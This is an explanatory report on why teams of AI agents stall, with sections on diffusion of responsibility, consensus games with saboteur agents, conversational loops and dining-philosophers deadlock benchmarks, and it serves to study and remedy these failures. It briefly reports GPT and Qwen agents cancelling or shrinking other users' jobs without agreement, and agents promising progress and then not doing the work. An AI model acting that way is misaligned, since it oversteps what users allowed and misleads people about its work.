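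Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 points more sepsis cases than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gap could be explained by differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes. Adjusting for testing reduced the gap to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction came with the last step, but an agent can only fix a problem it has found, so the figures do not cleanly separate failures to look for problems from failures to act on them.

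The 84% is an association too. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, so the arrangement caused the total gap. But they did not assign the testing or fixing, so something else, such as a more cautious approach from the start, could have led to both more fixes and a safer program. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The share was 56% for Opus 4.7, 79% for Mythos Preview and over 100% for Opus 4.6.

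The same analysis explained much less on a second task, in which agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles. The recommendations were supposed to attract views and avoid misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Single agents scored 12.4 points higher than teams on avoiding misinformation. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for only 16% of that advantage, and the effect was not statistically significant. Teams discovered the problem in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

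### Why agents hold back

One explanation is that agents stay within the task they were given. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, saw this in earlier work on the same two programming tasks. Teams split the problem into parts that agents solved separately, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system.

An agent is often right to stay within its assignment. Developers train models to follow specifications closely, and as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, an agent that goes beyond its assignment can do harm. A programmer that rewrites a colleague's module may undo a deliberate choice or break something it has never seen. If all eight programmers did this at once, they would overwrite one another's work. The fault in the sepsis team was in how the manager divided the work, because none of the eight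 assignments included checking the finished program.

The scope of an agent's assignment explains less in the computing budget case, where an agent could take a useful step within it. Rosa, for example, had explicitly allowed her agent to postpone her job.

Agents may also expect someone else to act. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 research on the bystander effect. They found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present. The falling participation rates fit this account, and so do the sepsis transcripts in which an agent names someone else who should fix the problem. But neither study separated the effect of this expectation from other possible causes. A direct test would keep the scenario the same and vary only how many capable colleagues the prompt describes.

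A third possible reason for low participation is caution about overriding peers, though it cannot be the main one, because participation also fell steeply in teams running on GPT-5.6-sol, which were much less cautious. In the API-key environment, Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without agreement or notice, and Sonnet 5 agents did so about once in every two runs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did it four to seven times per run. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so restraint may have lowered the Claude teams' scores somewhat. Restraint also protects users from having a stranger's agent cancel their work overnight.

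Finally, the group may lack an agent whose job is to rank everyone's needs. The clearest evidence comes from Paliskara and colleagues' merge-queue environment. Four agents must each repair a proposed change to a shared software project and get it accepted before a release deadline. Every change must pass automated tests, but the one or two machines that run them cannot handle all four changes in time.

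These agents were active and had instructions to get the most valuable set of changes accepted. Even so, teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for coordinators. Among pairs of accepted changes, teams put the more valuable one first in 19% to 49% of cases, below the 50% expected from a random order, while coordinators did so in 97% to 100%. Each agent pursued its own user's change, and nobody enforced a common order.

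This explanation covers the most cases of the four. It fits the budget, the merge queue and the sepsis program, but it explains the clinic less well, because the agent with all the facts there could have booked the patient without any overall plan.

### Conformity and rigid prices

Two other experiments produced results that resemble deferral but have different causes. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested whether models adopt a wrong answer from their peers. Each model had to connect three facts in a log to find an identification code, and the prompt also suggested a wrong code. In some trials, the prompt added that a panel of two, three or five AI auditors, who existed only as names in the prompt, had unanimously chosen the wrong code.

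When the prompts included software bug reports as background, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% with no auditors to 23% with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 100% to 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 100%. The model under test was the only one that could answer, so it had no other agent to leave the work to.

The pattern also fits conformity better than diffusion of responsibility. With five auditors instead of two, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the bug-report prompts rose to 37%, although the mix of auditors also changed. A single auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most four points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The exception was GPT-5.4 on prompts with long chats as background, where one silent auditor reduced accuracy from 98% to 25%, though the model usually didn't adopt the wrong code. This is closer to reduced effort, but the model was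 still giving an answer rather than acting in a shared world.

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices in a simulated Nepalese town. When tourists arrived twelve times as often, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but wages hardly differed and owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices. Agents who received a cash grant still had 97% of it 13 simulated days later.

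The agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run, but they do not seem to have been waiting for one another. An owner can change a price without anyone's help or consent, and the agents had no common goal that required them to coordinate. Regmi and colleagues note that the menus were also partly rigid by design. They did not separate the effect of the design from that of the agents' behavior, or test whether a reminder would help.

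The town's agents also failed in 94% to 97% of their attempts to start a conversation, most often because the platform limited the number of simultaneous conversations. They kept sending invitations after thousands of identical error messages. This repetition resembles a livelock, but the obstacle was a rule of the simulation rather than the other agents' behaviour.

### Giving someone the job

Both research groups tested ways to make teams work better, but only on Claude models, so it is unknown whether these methods would help GPT or Qwen teams.

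For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to direct the others. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In the other, the lead could only advise, and users told their agents to follow its decisions. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. The lead therefore didn't need sole control to improve results, at least when the other agents had instructions to cooperate.

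When further told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a lead also beat the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users, but not sixteen. That comparison favours the lead, which was told to aim for the most good per token, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". API errors also removed about half of the Sonnet 5 runs in several versions of the test.

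Leads were less dependable in the merge queue. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible value for the queue's hardest scenario, which had a single test machine.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with a shared charter, no lead | 81 | 58 |
| Agents know the priority order, no lead | 97 | 67 |
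| Same, and the lowest-priority change drops out | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and agents know the priority order | 45 | 67 |
| Same, and the lead drops the lowest-priority change | 95 | 96 |

Adding a lead without guidance worsened the results for both models. The most consistent arrangement combined a lead, a priority order from the human release manager and an immediate decision about which change to drop. Without a lead, the priority order alone was enough for Opus 5, while Sonnet 5 also needed the instruction to drop the last change. The charter, which asked agents to treat the four changes as one release and agree on an order early, helped only Opus 5. Each arrangement with a priority order was tested in four or five runs, so the differences between them are uncertain.

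A remedy can also hurt a team that was already coping. In the two easier scenarios, Opus 5 teams reached about 90% without help, but only about 80% when their agents had both the priority order and the instruction to drop the last change.

In the clinic, written rules raised the success rate without a coordinator. Agents had to look for a routine appointment to move before offering an urgent patient an alternative or a later date. If another caller gave news about a patient, as Dennis Ashfold's daughter did, the desk that heard it had to act immediately. Agents also had to book the patient before ending the call. With all three rules, success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. These rates were higher than the 84% and 74% achieved with coordinators, but the coordinators did not receive the rules.

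Every combination that Paliskara and colleagues tried included the rule against alternatives. Opus 5 performed about the same whatever else the combination included. Sonnet 5 did nine points better when the combination included the rule about acting on news from other callers than when it included one that told agents to look for an open slot only once.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similar assignment of responsibility on the sepsis task. The manager named one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another version, the manager first wrote a document that set out the safety requirements for everyone. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points.

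| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +60 | +36 | +35 | +1 | +5 |
| Safety lead | +79 | +23 | +38 | +16 | −1 |
| Safety document | +54 | +16 | +7 | +5 | +11 |
| Safety lead and document | +84 | +29 | +36 | +19 | +11 |
| Group chat | +54 | +16 | −3 | 0 | +6 |

The combination of lead and document was the most reliable. The two seem to work differently. Teams with a lead tested the program and fixed problems more often. The document did not increase testing or discovery, but it probably made programmers more cautious in their own modules. On the news task, the combination recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points that separated teams from single agents, while a lead alone recovered 1.5.

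Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did requiring them to report safety concerns to the manager. Naming one agent with the authority to make changes worked better than giving everyone the same duty, which fits the idea that the goal had lacked an owner. But authority over a single step may not be enough. In Paliskara and colleagues' personal-assistant environment, allowing only a lead agent to check out did no better than running the task again.

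Communication helped in some settings and not in others. On the sepsis task, the group chat brought large gains for Mythos Preview, moderate gains for Opus 4.7, and little or no gain for the other models. Messages clearly helped agents share the computing budget, and silent teams did far worse at it than teams that could talk. In the clinic, silent teams matched or beat talking teams for four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81% of cases and talking teams in 70%. Agents on silent teams there could still see one another's work in the shared patient notes and calendar.

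On both programming tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues tested peer review by separate reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager. They also tried each version with instructions to check how a module affected the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

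## Discussions that do not end in a decision or an act

Exchanging messages helped some of the teams that shared a budget or wrote a hospital program, but did little for others. One reason is that a conversation can use up a group's turns without producing a decision, or produce a decision that no agent carries out. In the town hall, the baker, the teacher and the carpenter agree from the first message that someone should open the door, but they can keep agreeing past the time the meeting was due to end without anyone opening it.

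Agents easily enter such a discussion loop because each agent's message comes at the end of the next agent's prompt. If the message contains a question or a thank-you, the most likely continuation is another message of the same kind. After ten rounds, the transcript contains thirty polite turns and no example of anyone taking the key. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, cites earlier research in which language models fell into self-reinforcing repetition. It also cites a finding that reasoning models can loop because they avoid a harder but correct action.

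Restating the agreement does not end the discussion. A message such as "Yes, one of us should open it" looks like every message before it and gives the program and the other agents no sign that the discussion is over. A group may never agree, it may agree without any agent treating the matter as closed, or it may settle the matter and then not do the work.

### Groups that never agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents about the easiest agreement task possible. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, all agents announce a number and a short reason, read one another's announcements, and vote to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all its agents then hold the same number and that number is one of the starting numbers. No agent has a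 stake in which number the group chooses.

Groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models from 2025, played 600 games and succeeded in 41.6% of them. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Groups that failed usually ran out of rounds and seldom settled on a bad number.

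The agents could have solved the task in two rounds by following a simple rule of announcing their starting numbers and then all switching to the lowest. But they had no such rule, and faced the same difficulty as identical agents choosing who moves first. They were prompted to look for the number most agents were proposing. More than half the time, eight agents start with eight different numbers, so there is no such number, and if each moves towards a different agent's number, they may be just as far apart in the next round.

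Some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, even in games where there were none. Removing the warning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved the time its groups took to converge. An agent that doubts its colleagues has a reason to vote "continue" even when all the numbers match, so some groups that timed out may have already agreed.

Berdoz and colleagues then added real saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse. The saboteurs mostly kept groups from finishing and rarely steered them to an invalid result.

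These results probably understate what current models can do. Copies of GPT-5.2 did much better than chance in Hayler and colleagues' lever game without exchanging any messages. But no one has yet run the number game with sixteen players on models of that class, and the decline with group size is the result most relevant to large simulations.

### A filter that restored agreement

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that giving agents more time was not enough to ensure agreement. They used a similar number game with fifteen honest agents, all running on the very small model Llama 3.2 3B, and a varying number of saboteurs instructed to pull the group's numbers up or down. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds, with no vote to stop, and the group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end.

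According to a classical theorem, when every agent can message every other, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists if and only if the total number of agents is at least 3B + 1, where B is the number of saboteurs. Fifteen honest agents can therefore withstand up to seven saboteurs. With six saboteurs, the language-model agents failed in all ten runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable procedure exists, because a model improvising from a prompt is not following one.

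Anand and Pappas took the first step of such a procedure from the classical literature and wrapped it around the agents. It works as follows:

1. The program collects the numbers that the agents proposed in the last round.
2. It sorts them from lowest to highest.
3. It deletes the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the largest number of saboteurs the designer expects.
4. It puts the remaining numbers into each honest agent's prompt, and the model proposes a new number.

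Suppose the proposals are 3, 21, 22, 22, 24, 25 and 49, and f is 1. The program deletes 3 and 49, and the agents see only numbers from 21 to 25. A saboteur's number can remain only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. For a number above every honest one to remain, the program would have to delete f other numbers at least as high. Those would also have to come from saboteurs, making f + 1 saboteurs in total. As long as each honest agent picks a number within the range it sees, the group's range cannot widen.

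With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run. In a check at three temperatures with two or four saboteurs, unfiltered groups agreed in zero to eight of ten runs, and filtered groups in nine or ten. Even with no saboteurs, the filter raised agreement from six runs in ten to all ten when f was set to 6.

If a filtering program deletes twelve of about fifteen numbers, each agent sees only two or three from the middle, so the program has made most of the decision before the models see any numbers. Sorting gave the agents a common point to move towards, which they had lacked.

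The test was favourable to the filter because the saboteurs pushed towards the extremes, which the filter deletes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler saboteur could stay within the honest range. On a second network, where agents could message only some of the others, groups agreed in most runs with up to four saboteurs even without the filter, so it added little. The filter also requires options that the program can sort. "The baker takes the key" is neither higher nor lower than "the carpenter takes the key", so a group choosing between plans or people needs some other rule.

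### Agreement that nobody treats as final

The best-known early loops began after the agents had finished their work. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues paired two agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one to give instructions and one to carry them out. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly. In some cases the agents even acknowledged the loop but still continued it.

Li and colleagues had required the agent that did the work to end each solution with the words "Next request" to keep the conversation moving. To stop these conversations, they told the instructing agent to send a special closing word, alone, when the task was complete, and the program then ended the chat. The program also ended any conversation that went three rounds without an instruction or reached 40 messages. The 40-message limit was partly meant to control cost. Because the model rereads the whole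 conversation before each new message, a chat of 40 messages costs about four times as much as one of 20.

In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley published MAST, a taxonomy of failures across many multi-agent systems. Two of its categories describe related problems. In *step repetition*, an agent repeats completed steps without progress, and in *unawareness of termination conditions*, it fails to recognise that the task is complete. According to the MAST figures reproduced in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), step repetition accounts for 15.7% of failures and unawareness of termination conditions for 12.4%. These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, which are several generations behind the current ones.

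When the same work applied MAST's labels to somewhat newer models, repetition was still the most common failure, with 36 instances for Gemini 3 Flash and 86 for GPT-OSS-120B. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones. Repeating a step can be part of ordinary exploration, so counting repeated steps overstates the number of stalls. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cannot help correct for this because its taxonomy draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

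*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires agents that share a process, so it does not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Loops between separately run agents have to be found in their messages instead, and most of the evidence for them comes from individual cases.

The longest documented case is in *Agents of Chaos*. The researchers instructed two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each message from the other with a comment and a new question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents drifted into designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

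Ash and Flux were following instructions, since every reply had to contain a question, so the case mainly shows that nothing in such a setup ends the conversation. Without that instruction, the agents did stop. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking for modified files until nothing changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes. When the two agents only had to compare notes on their projects, Flux mistook its own messages for a twin's, but cleared up the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes. An apparent endless loop that had alarmed the agents' owner into shutting Flux down inspired the experiment, but a person was later found to have been prompting the two agents every few messages.

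In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), AI agents running a small shop in the company's offices fell into conversational loops that no one had asked for. The shopkeeper, Claudius, reported to a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, and both ran on the same Claude model. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius answered with an "ultimate final confirmation" and a list of completion metrics. Both messages declared the matter finished, but the program still delivered each one to the other agent as something to answer. Anthropic eventually reduced the rambling with firmer prompts.

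Agents may be more likely to drift this way when they have nothing left to decide. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher describes open-ended conversations between instances of Claude and says that nearly all of them moved through philosophy into "spirals of gratitude". These exchanges resemble what Claudius and Cash produced when they were supposed to be running a shop, but the open-ended conversations had no task and so were not stalls.

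Agents can also fail to reach a decision when they agree with a proposal and keep adding to it. In the AI Village, a long-running project, agents from several companies share a group chat and spend one to three weeks on each goal. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes their discussion of what to do with a tool for hiring humans. One agent proposed an artwork visible from space, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the others had praised the idea and added buried time capsules, sensor data, a schedule across 24 time zones and an analytics dashboard. Each addition was a sensible response to the one before, but no agent settled the plan so that work could start.

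Kozobarich reports the same pattern in an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall. Hall's agents were supposed to write a constitution and then use it to recommend policies. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, although they had incentives to do the reverse. As in the CAMEL loops, the agents noticed the problem, and one warned against getting bogged down in process, but they kept drafting.

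### Decisions that nobody carries out

A group can end its discussion and still do nothing. Li and colleagues saw a version of this with only two agents, where the one assigned the work sometimes answered "I will..." and then did not do it. In a larger group, such a promise can do more harm because the other agents have reason to think that someone has taken the job.

In several episodes from the AI Village, agents planned or documented a task instead of doing it. According to AI Digest, which runs the project, agents in a 2025 charity campaign tended to write coordination documents instead of raising funds. Later that year, they spent two weeks writing up a set of tests that they were also supposed to take. Once told to take them, one agent completed more than 50. These descriptions come from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. If the summaries are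 right, the agents could do the work all along, and telling them to begin was enough to get them started.

The most detailed account is *The Door Was Never Locked*, by the developer kody-w. It describes a social network of 100 agents that runs in rounds, with each round's output becoming the next round's input. The developer told the agents to stop discussing and start building, and directed them to a Mars colony simulator whose eight modules needed connecting. Over 33 rounds, or about 18 hours, they opened 13 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that take effect only when someone merges them. They also wrote more than 600 comments, completed four code reviews and worked out the order in which to merge the changes, but they didn't merge any of them.

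Part of the cause was that the agents could propose changes but lacked permission to merge them. They also posted their reviews in discussion threads, where an approval cannot lead to a merge, rather than on the pull requests. kody-w blames this on the design, saying it put the review tools in the wrong place.

Eventually one agent asked whether anyone had requested access, and nobody had. Another opened a prediction market, which gave a 35% chance that someone would request it by the next round. After three more comments about filing a request, an agent filed the request. The developer saw it and merged four of the pull requests in the order the agents had worked out.

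The title of the account is a little misleading, because the agents did not have permission to merge the changes and could only have asked for it. The episode still counts as a stall, since they could have asked from the first round. One agent in the group attributed the delay to an assumption that somebody else would handle delivery, which is diffusion of responsibility. But this is one person's report of a single uncontrolled run, so we cannot tell from it whether the agents would have merged the changes promptly if they had had permission, or whether a smaller group would have asked sooner.

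A decision can also fail because its next step belongs to an agent that is not acting. AI Digest reports that a Gemini agent in the AI Village posted the same message about waiting for GPT-5 eleven times in 17 minutes. The agent stopped when Claude Opus 4.1 asked what simple action it could take instead. AI Digest also reports that, a few days later, a human organiser had to tell the whole group to stop waiting.

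### Rules that close a discussion

Discussions break down at different points, so they need different rules. A group that cannot agree needs a deadline and a way to decide. One that has agreed but keeps talking needs a message that ends the discussion, and one that doesn't carry out its decisions needs to assign each task to a particular agent.

A *deadline* limits the number of rounds or messages. By itself, it ends the discussion but does not produce a decision. The agents in Berdoz and colleagues' game knew that they had 50 rounds, and most of the groups that failed did so by reaching the limit. A deadline therefore needs a default that takes effect when it passes, such as "if there is no decision after three rounds, the baker opens the door". The limit also should not be too tight, since Hasan and BusiReddyGari's agents needed more than one round of messages to stop deadlocking.

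A vote needs rules for what the options are, how many votes an option needs, and how to break a tie. In the number game, the agents voted on whether to stop, not on which number to adopt. Two-thirds of them could end the game while the rest still held other numbers, and the group would fail. If the agents had voted on the number itself, with the most popular number winning and ties going to the lowest, every group would have decided in one round.

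That rule always produces a result, but the result may have little support. If eight agents name eight different numbers, the tie-break alone decides. This is fine when any number will do, but when a wrong choice would be harmful, as in deciding which patient loses an appointment, a designer may prefer a higher threshold and a cautious default. It also makes sense for agents to vote simultaneously. Shehata and Li found that some models adopt a wrong answer when told that their peers have chosen it, so an early vote could influence later ones.

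An *explicit closing message* works only if the program acts on it. The closing word in CAMEL ended the conversation because the program then stopped giving the agents turns. Claudius and Cash could write "final" without ending theirs, because their program did not act on the word. The rules should also specify who may close a discussion. In CAMEL, only the instructing agent could. If every member has to confirm that the discussion is over, the group has to reach a second agreement, and each confirmation is another message to answer.

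Agents can also stop too early. Kozobarich reports that when one agent in the Village announced it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same. After a series of broken sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end. A program can guard against this by checking closing messages against the shared state. It might accept "the task is done" only if the door is open, and "we have decided" only if the message names one of the options.

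Finally, each decision needs *a named agent to carry it out*, an action and a deadline. This rule has the best experimental support of these, because Srinivasan and colleagues' teams generally wrote safer programs when one programmer was responsible for the whole program and had the authority to change it. The program should also check that the agent has permission to act. In the Mars project, "coder-02 merges the first change" would have failed, while "coder-02 requests merge access this round" would have worked. kody-w plans to make such requests a standard response to any missing permission, and to move code reviews onto the pull requests so that approval and merging happen in the same place.

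At the town hall, all four rules fit into a few lines of code. Each agent votes for one of the three to open the door, and the program counts the votes, breaking ties alphabetically. It then posts the result, "the baker unlocks the door in the next step", and closes the chat. If the door is still locked after that step, the job passes to the carpenter.

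## Deadlock over shared resources: the dining philosophers tests

A group that decides quickly can still deadlock if each member needs several things at once, as the three agents with the key, the lantern and the ladder did. The standard test for such deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set in an exam in 1965, according to *Operational methods in semantics* (2025). Hasan and BusiReddyGari based DPBench on this problem and then ran a second version on newer models.

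### Dijkstra's table

Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* describes five philosophers at a round table who alternate between thinking and eating. Each philosopher shares one fork with each neighbour and needs both forks to eat. The philosophers represent programs, and the forks represent devices that only one program can use at a time.

In the obvious program, each philosopher waits for the left fork and takes it, does the same with the right fork, eats, and puts both down. This guarantees that two neighbours never eat at the same time. But if all five get hungry together, each takes the left fork and then waits forever for the right one, which a neighbour is holding.

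One way to prevent deadlock is to make picking up both forks a single action, so that a philosopher takes both or neither. This removes the "hold and wait" condition. Dijkstra preferred to get the same result with a shared record of who is thinking, hungry or eating. The program checks whether either neighbour is eating when a philosopher gets hungry, and whether either neighbour can start when a philosopher finishes.

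This record prevents deadlock, but two philosophers can still starve the one between them by eating in turn, so that the forks are never both free at once. Dijkstra thought this flaw would probably make the solution unacceptable in practice and suggested adding a state called "very hungry". For programs that compete to go first, he also ruled out any solution that allowed what he called "After you"-"After you"-blocking, however improbable.

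Another way to prevent deadlock is *resource ordering*. The designer numbers the forks, and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered of its two forks first. Four philosophers then reach left first and the fifth reaches right. Deadlock would require a ring of philosophers, each holding one fork and waiting for a higher-numbered one. The fork numbers would then have to rise all the way around the table and return to where they started, which is impossible. Lehmann and Rabin's coin-tossing method needs no numbers, but individual philosophers may still starve.

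### The benchmark, step by step

DPBench usually seats five agents that all run on the same model. At each step, an agent sees the state of its own two forks and the number of meals it has eaten, but not the rest of the table. It can grab its left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. An agent with two forks eats and then puts both down automatically. A run lasts at most 30 steps. In the simultaneous mode, if two agents try to grab the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. The default prompt explains what a deadlock is and asks the agents to avoid it, to eat as many meals as possible as a group, and to share them fairly.

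If the philosophers are numbered from 0 to 4 and each one's left fork has the same number, fork 1 lies between philosophers 0 and 1, and fork 0 between philosophers 4 and 0. If all five grab left in the first step, each takes the fork with their own number. No two want the same fork, so the rule for ties never applies. Each philosopher now has one fork and no forks remain, so the program records a deadlock and ends the run after a single step.

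This kind of deadlock occurs only when every agent holds its left fork or every agent holds its right fork, so a single agent that does something different prevents it.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested a prompt that builds in such a difference. Even-numbered philosophers must grab their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left, and anyone whose next fork is taken must wait. The run then goes as follows:

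1. Philosophers 0 and 1 both reach for fork 1, and 0 gets it. Philosophers 2 and 3 both reach for fork 3, and 2 gets it. Philosopher 4 takes fork 0 unopposed.
2. Philosopher 2 takes fork 2 and philosopher 4 takes fork 4, so each has a pair. Philosopher 0 wants fork 0, which 4 is holding. Philosophers 1 and 3 have nothing.
3. Philosophers 2 and 4 eat and put down their forks.
4. Philosophers 0 and 4 both reach for fork 0. Philosopher 0 gets it because of the lower number, and eats in the next step.

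This parity rule is another form of resource ordering. If the forks are ranked 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, every philosopher first reaches for whichever of their two forks comes earlier in the ranking.

The rule prevents deadlock but not starvation. If the trace continues to step 30, the group eats 22 meals. Philosopher 2 gets ten, philosophers 0 and 4 get six each, and philosophers 1 and 3 get none because they keep losing their first fork to a lower-numbered neighbour. The trace gives 0.733 meals per step, exactly the average that Hasan and BusiReddyGari report, with no variation across 20 runs. It also reproduces their fairness score of 0.409, if that score is one minus the Gini index of inequality, scaled for five agents. So the agents probably followed the rule exactly in every run, and two of the five never ate. Rotating the priority in ties would have given those two a chance to eat.

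### How often the models deadlocked

The table shows results with the default prompt and no messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each figure comes from 20 runs for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, and from 30 for the rest. The random player picks each of the four actions with equal probability.

| Agent | Deadlock, simultaneous (%) | Deadlock, sequential (%) | Meals per step, simultaneous |
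|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 (11.2–46.9) | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 (34.2–74.2) | 60.0 (38.7–78.1) | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0 (48.1–85.5) | 25.0 (11.2–46.9) | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 (59.1–88.2) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 (74.4–96.5) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) | 0.146 |
| Random play | 13.3 (5.3–29.7) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) | 0.303 |

In the simultaneous mode, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with that of random play. Five copies of a model that tends to choose "grab left" often all grab the same side, which random players seldom do.

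A high deadlock rate did not always mean few meals. Agents running GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 ate almost equally often, and about 50% more often than the random players. If Grok's deadlocked runs had produced no meals, its other runs would have needed about 1.5 meals per step to account for its total, which is impossible with five forks. Many of its deadlocks must therefore have happened after some agents had eaten.

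Taking turns got rid of deadlock for three of the five models. In the sequential mode, an agent can see that a neighbour has just taken a fork and adjust. Suppose philosophers 0 to 3 have each taken their left fork. If philosopher 4 waits instead of taking the last fork, philosopher 3 can take it and eat.

Opus 4.5 did no better in the sequential mode than in the simultaneous mode. It chose to wait in about 36% of its sequential actions, compared with about 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many of its runs became long standoffs that counted as deadlocks at the time limit. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the waiting to a default habit rather than weaker reasoning, since Opus often managed the harder simultaneous mode. They think a higher temperature or a prompt against waiting would probably help, but they tried neither. One well-timed wait can prevent a deadlock, but when all the agents wait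 by habit, they are in the state Dijkstra called "After you"-"After you"-blocking.

Opus's 60% thus includes two kinds of stall, a closed ring of forks and repeated deferral. It is also unclear which time-outs count as deadlocks, since the runs under the parity rule evidently reached step 30 with two agents unfed but count as deadlock-free.

DPBench ends a run as soon as the agents deadlock, so its figures also do not show whether they would have recovered by releasing a fork. If all five released their forks together and grabbed the left ones again, the deadlock would become a livelock. The measured deadlock rate is therefore an upper limit on how often groups would stay deadlocked.

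### What ended the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried most of their changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest deadlock rate. All the results below are from the simultaneous mode. The rows for the default, one round of messages, and ten agents are based on 30 runs each, and the other rows on 20 each.

| Change | Deadlock (%) | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default prompt) | 90.0 (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0.830 |
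| Parity rule | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) | 0.733 | 0.409 |
| Randomised timing | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) | 0.275 | 0.512 |
| Reasoning about neighbours | 5.0 (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 | 0.623 |
| No stated goal | 100.0 (83.9–100.0) | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Memory of three steps | 85.0 (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 | 0.896 |
| Memory of five steps | 90.0 (69.9–97.2) | 0.272 | 0.756 |
| One round of messages | 86.7 (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 | 0.882 |
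| Three rounds of messages | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) | 0.557 | 0.692 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0 (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 | 0.641 |
| Ten agents | 10.0 (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 | 0.660 |

The fairness scores are easy to misread because a group in which nobody eats gets a perfect 1.000. The highest scores in the table mostly belong to groups that deadlocked early, when all members had eaten the same small amount.

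The parity rule produced the most meals of any change at a table of five, but also the least even distribution of meals. It removes the symmetry between odd and even seats. The default prompt already gave each agent a number but didn't connect that number to a fork. With the rule, the prompt is close to a complete program, so the result shows that Gemini can follow such a program but provides little evidence about whether it could have devised one.

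The prompt for *randomised timing* told agents to hold back sometimes for a turn or two, especially early on, and to act if they had waited long. This breaks the symmetry between agents by having them act at different times. Foster found that models sample poorly from stated probabilities, but precision matters little here, since one agent acting out of step is enough to prevent a circular wait. These groups were slow, eating about as often as random players and half as often as groups that reasoned about their neighbours.

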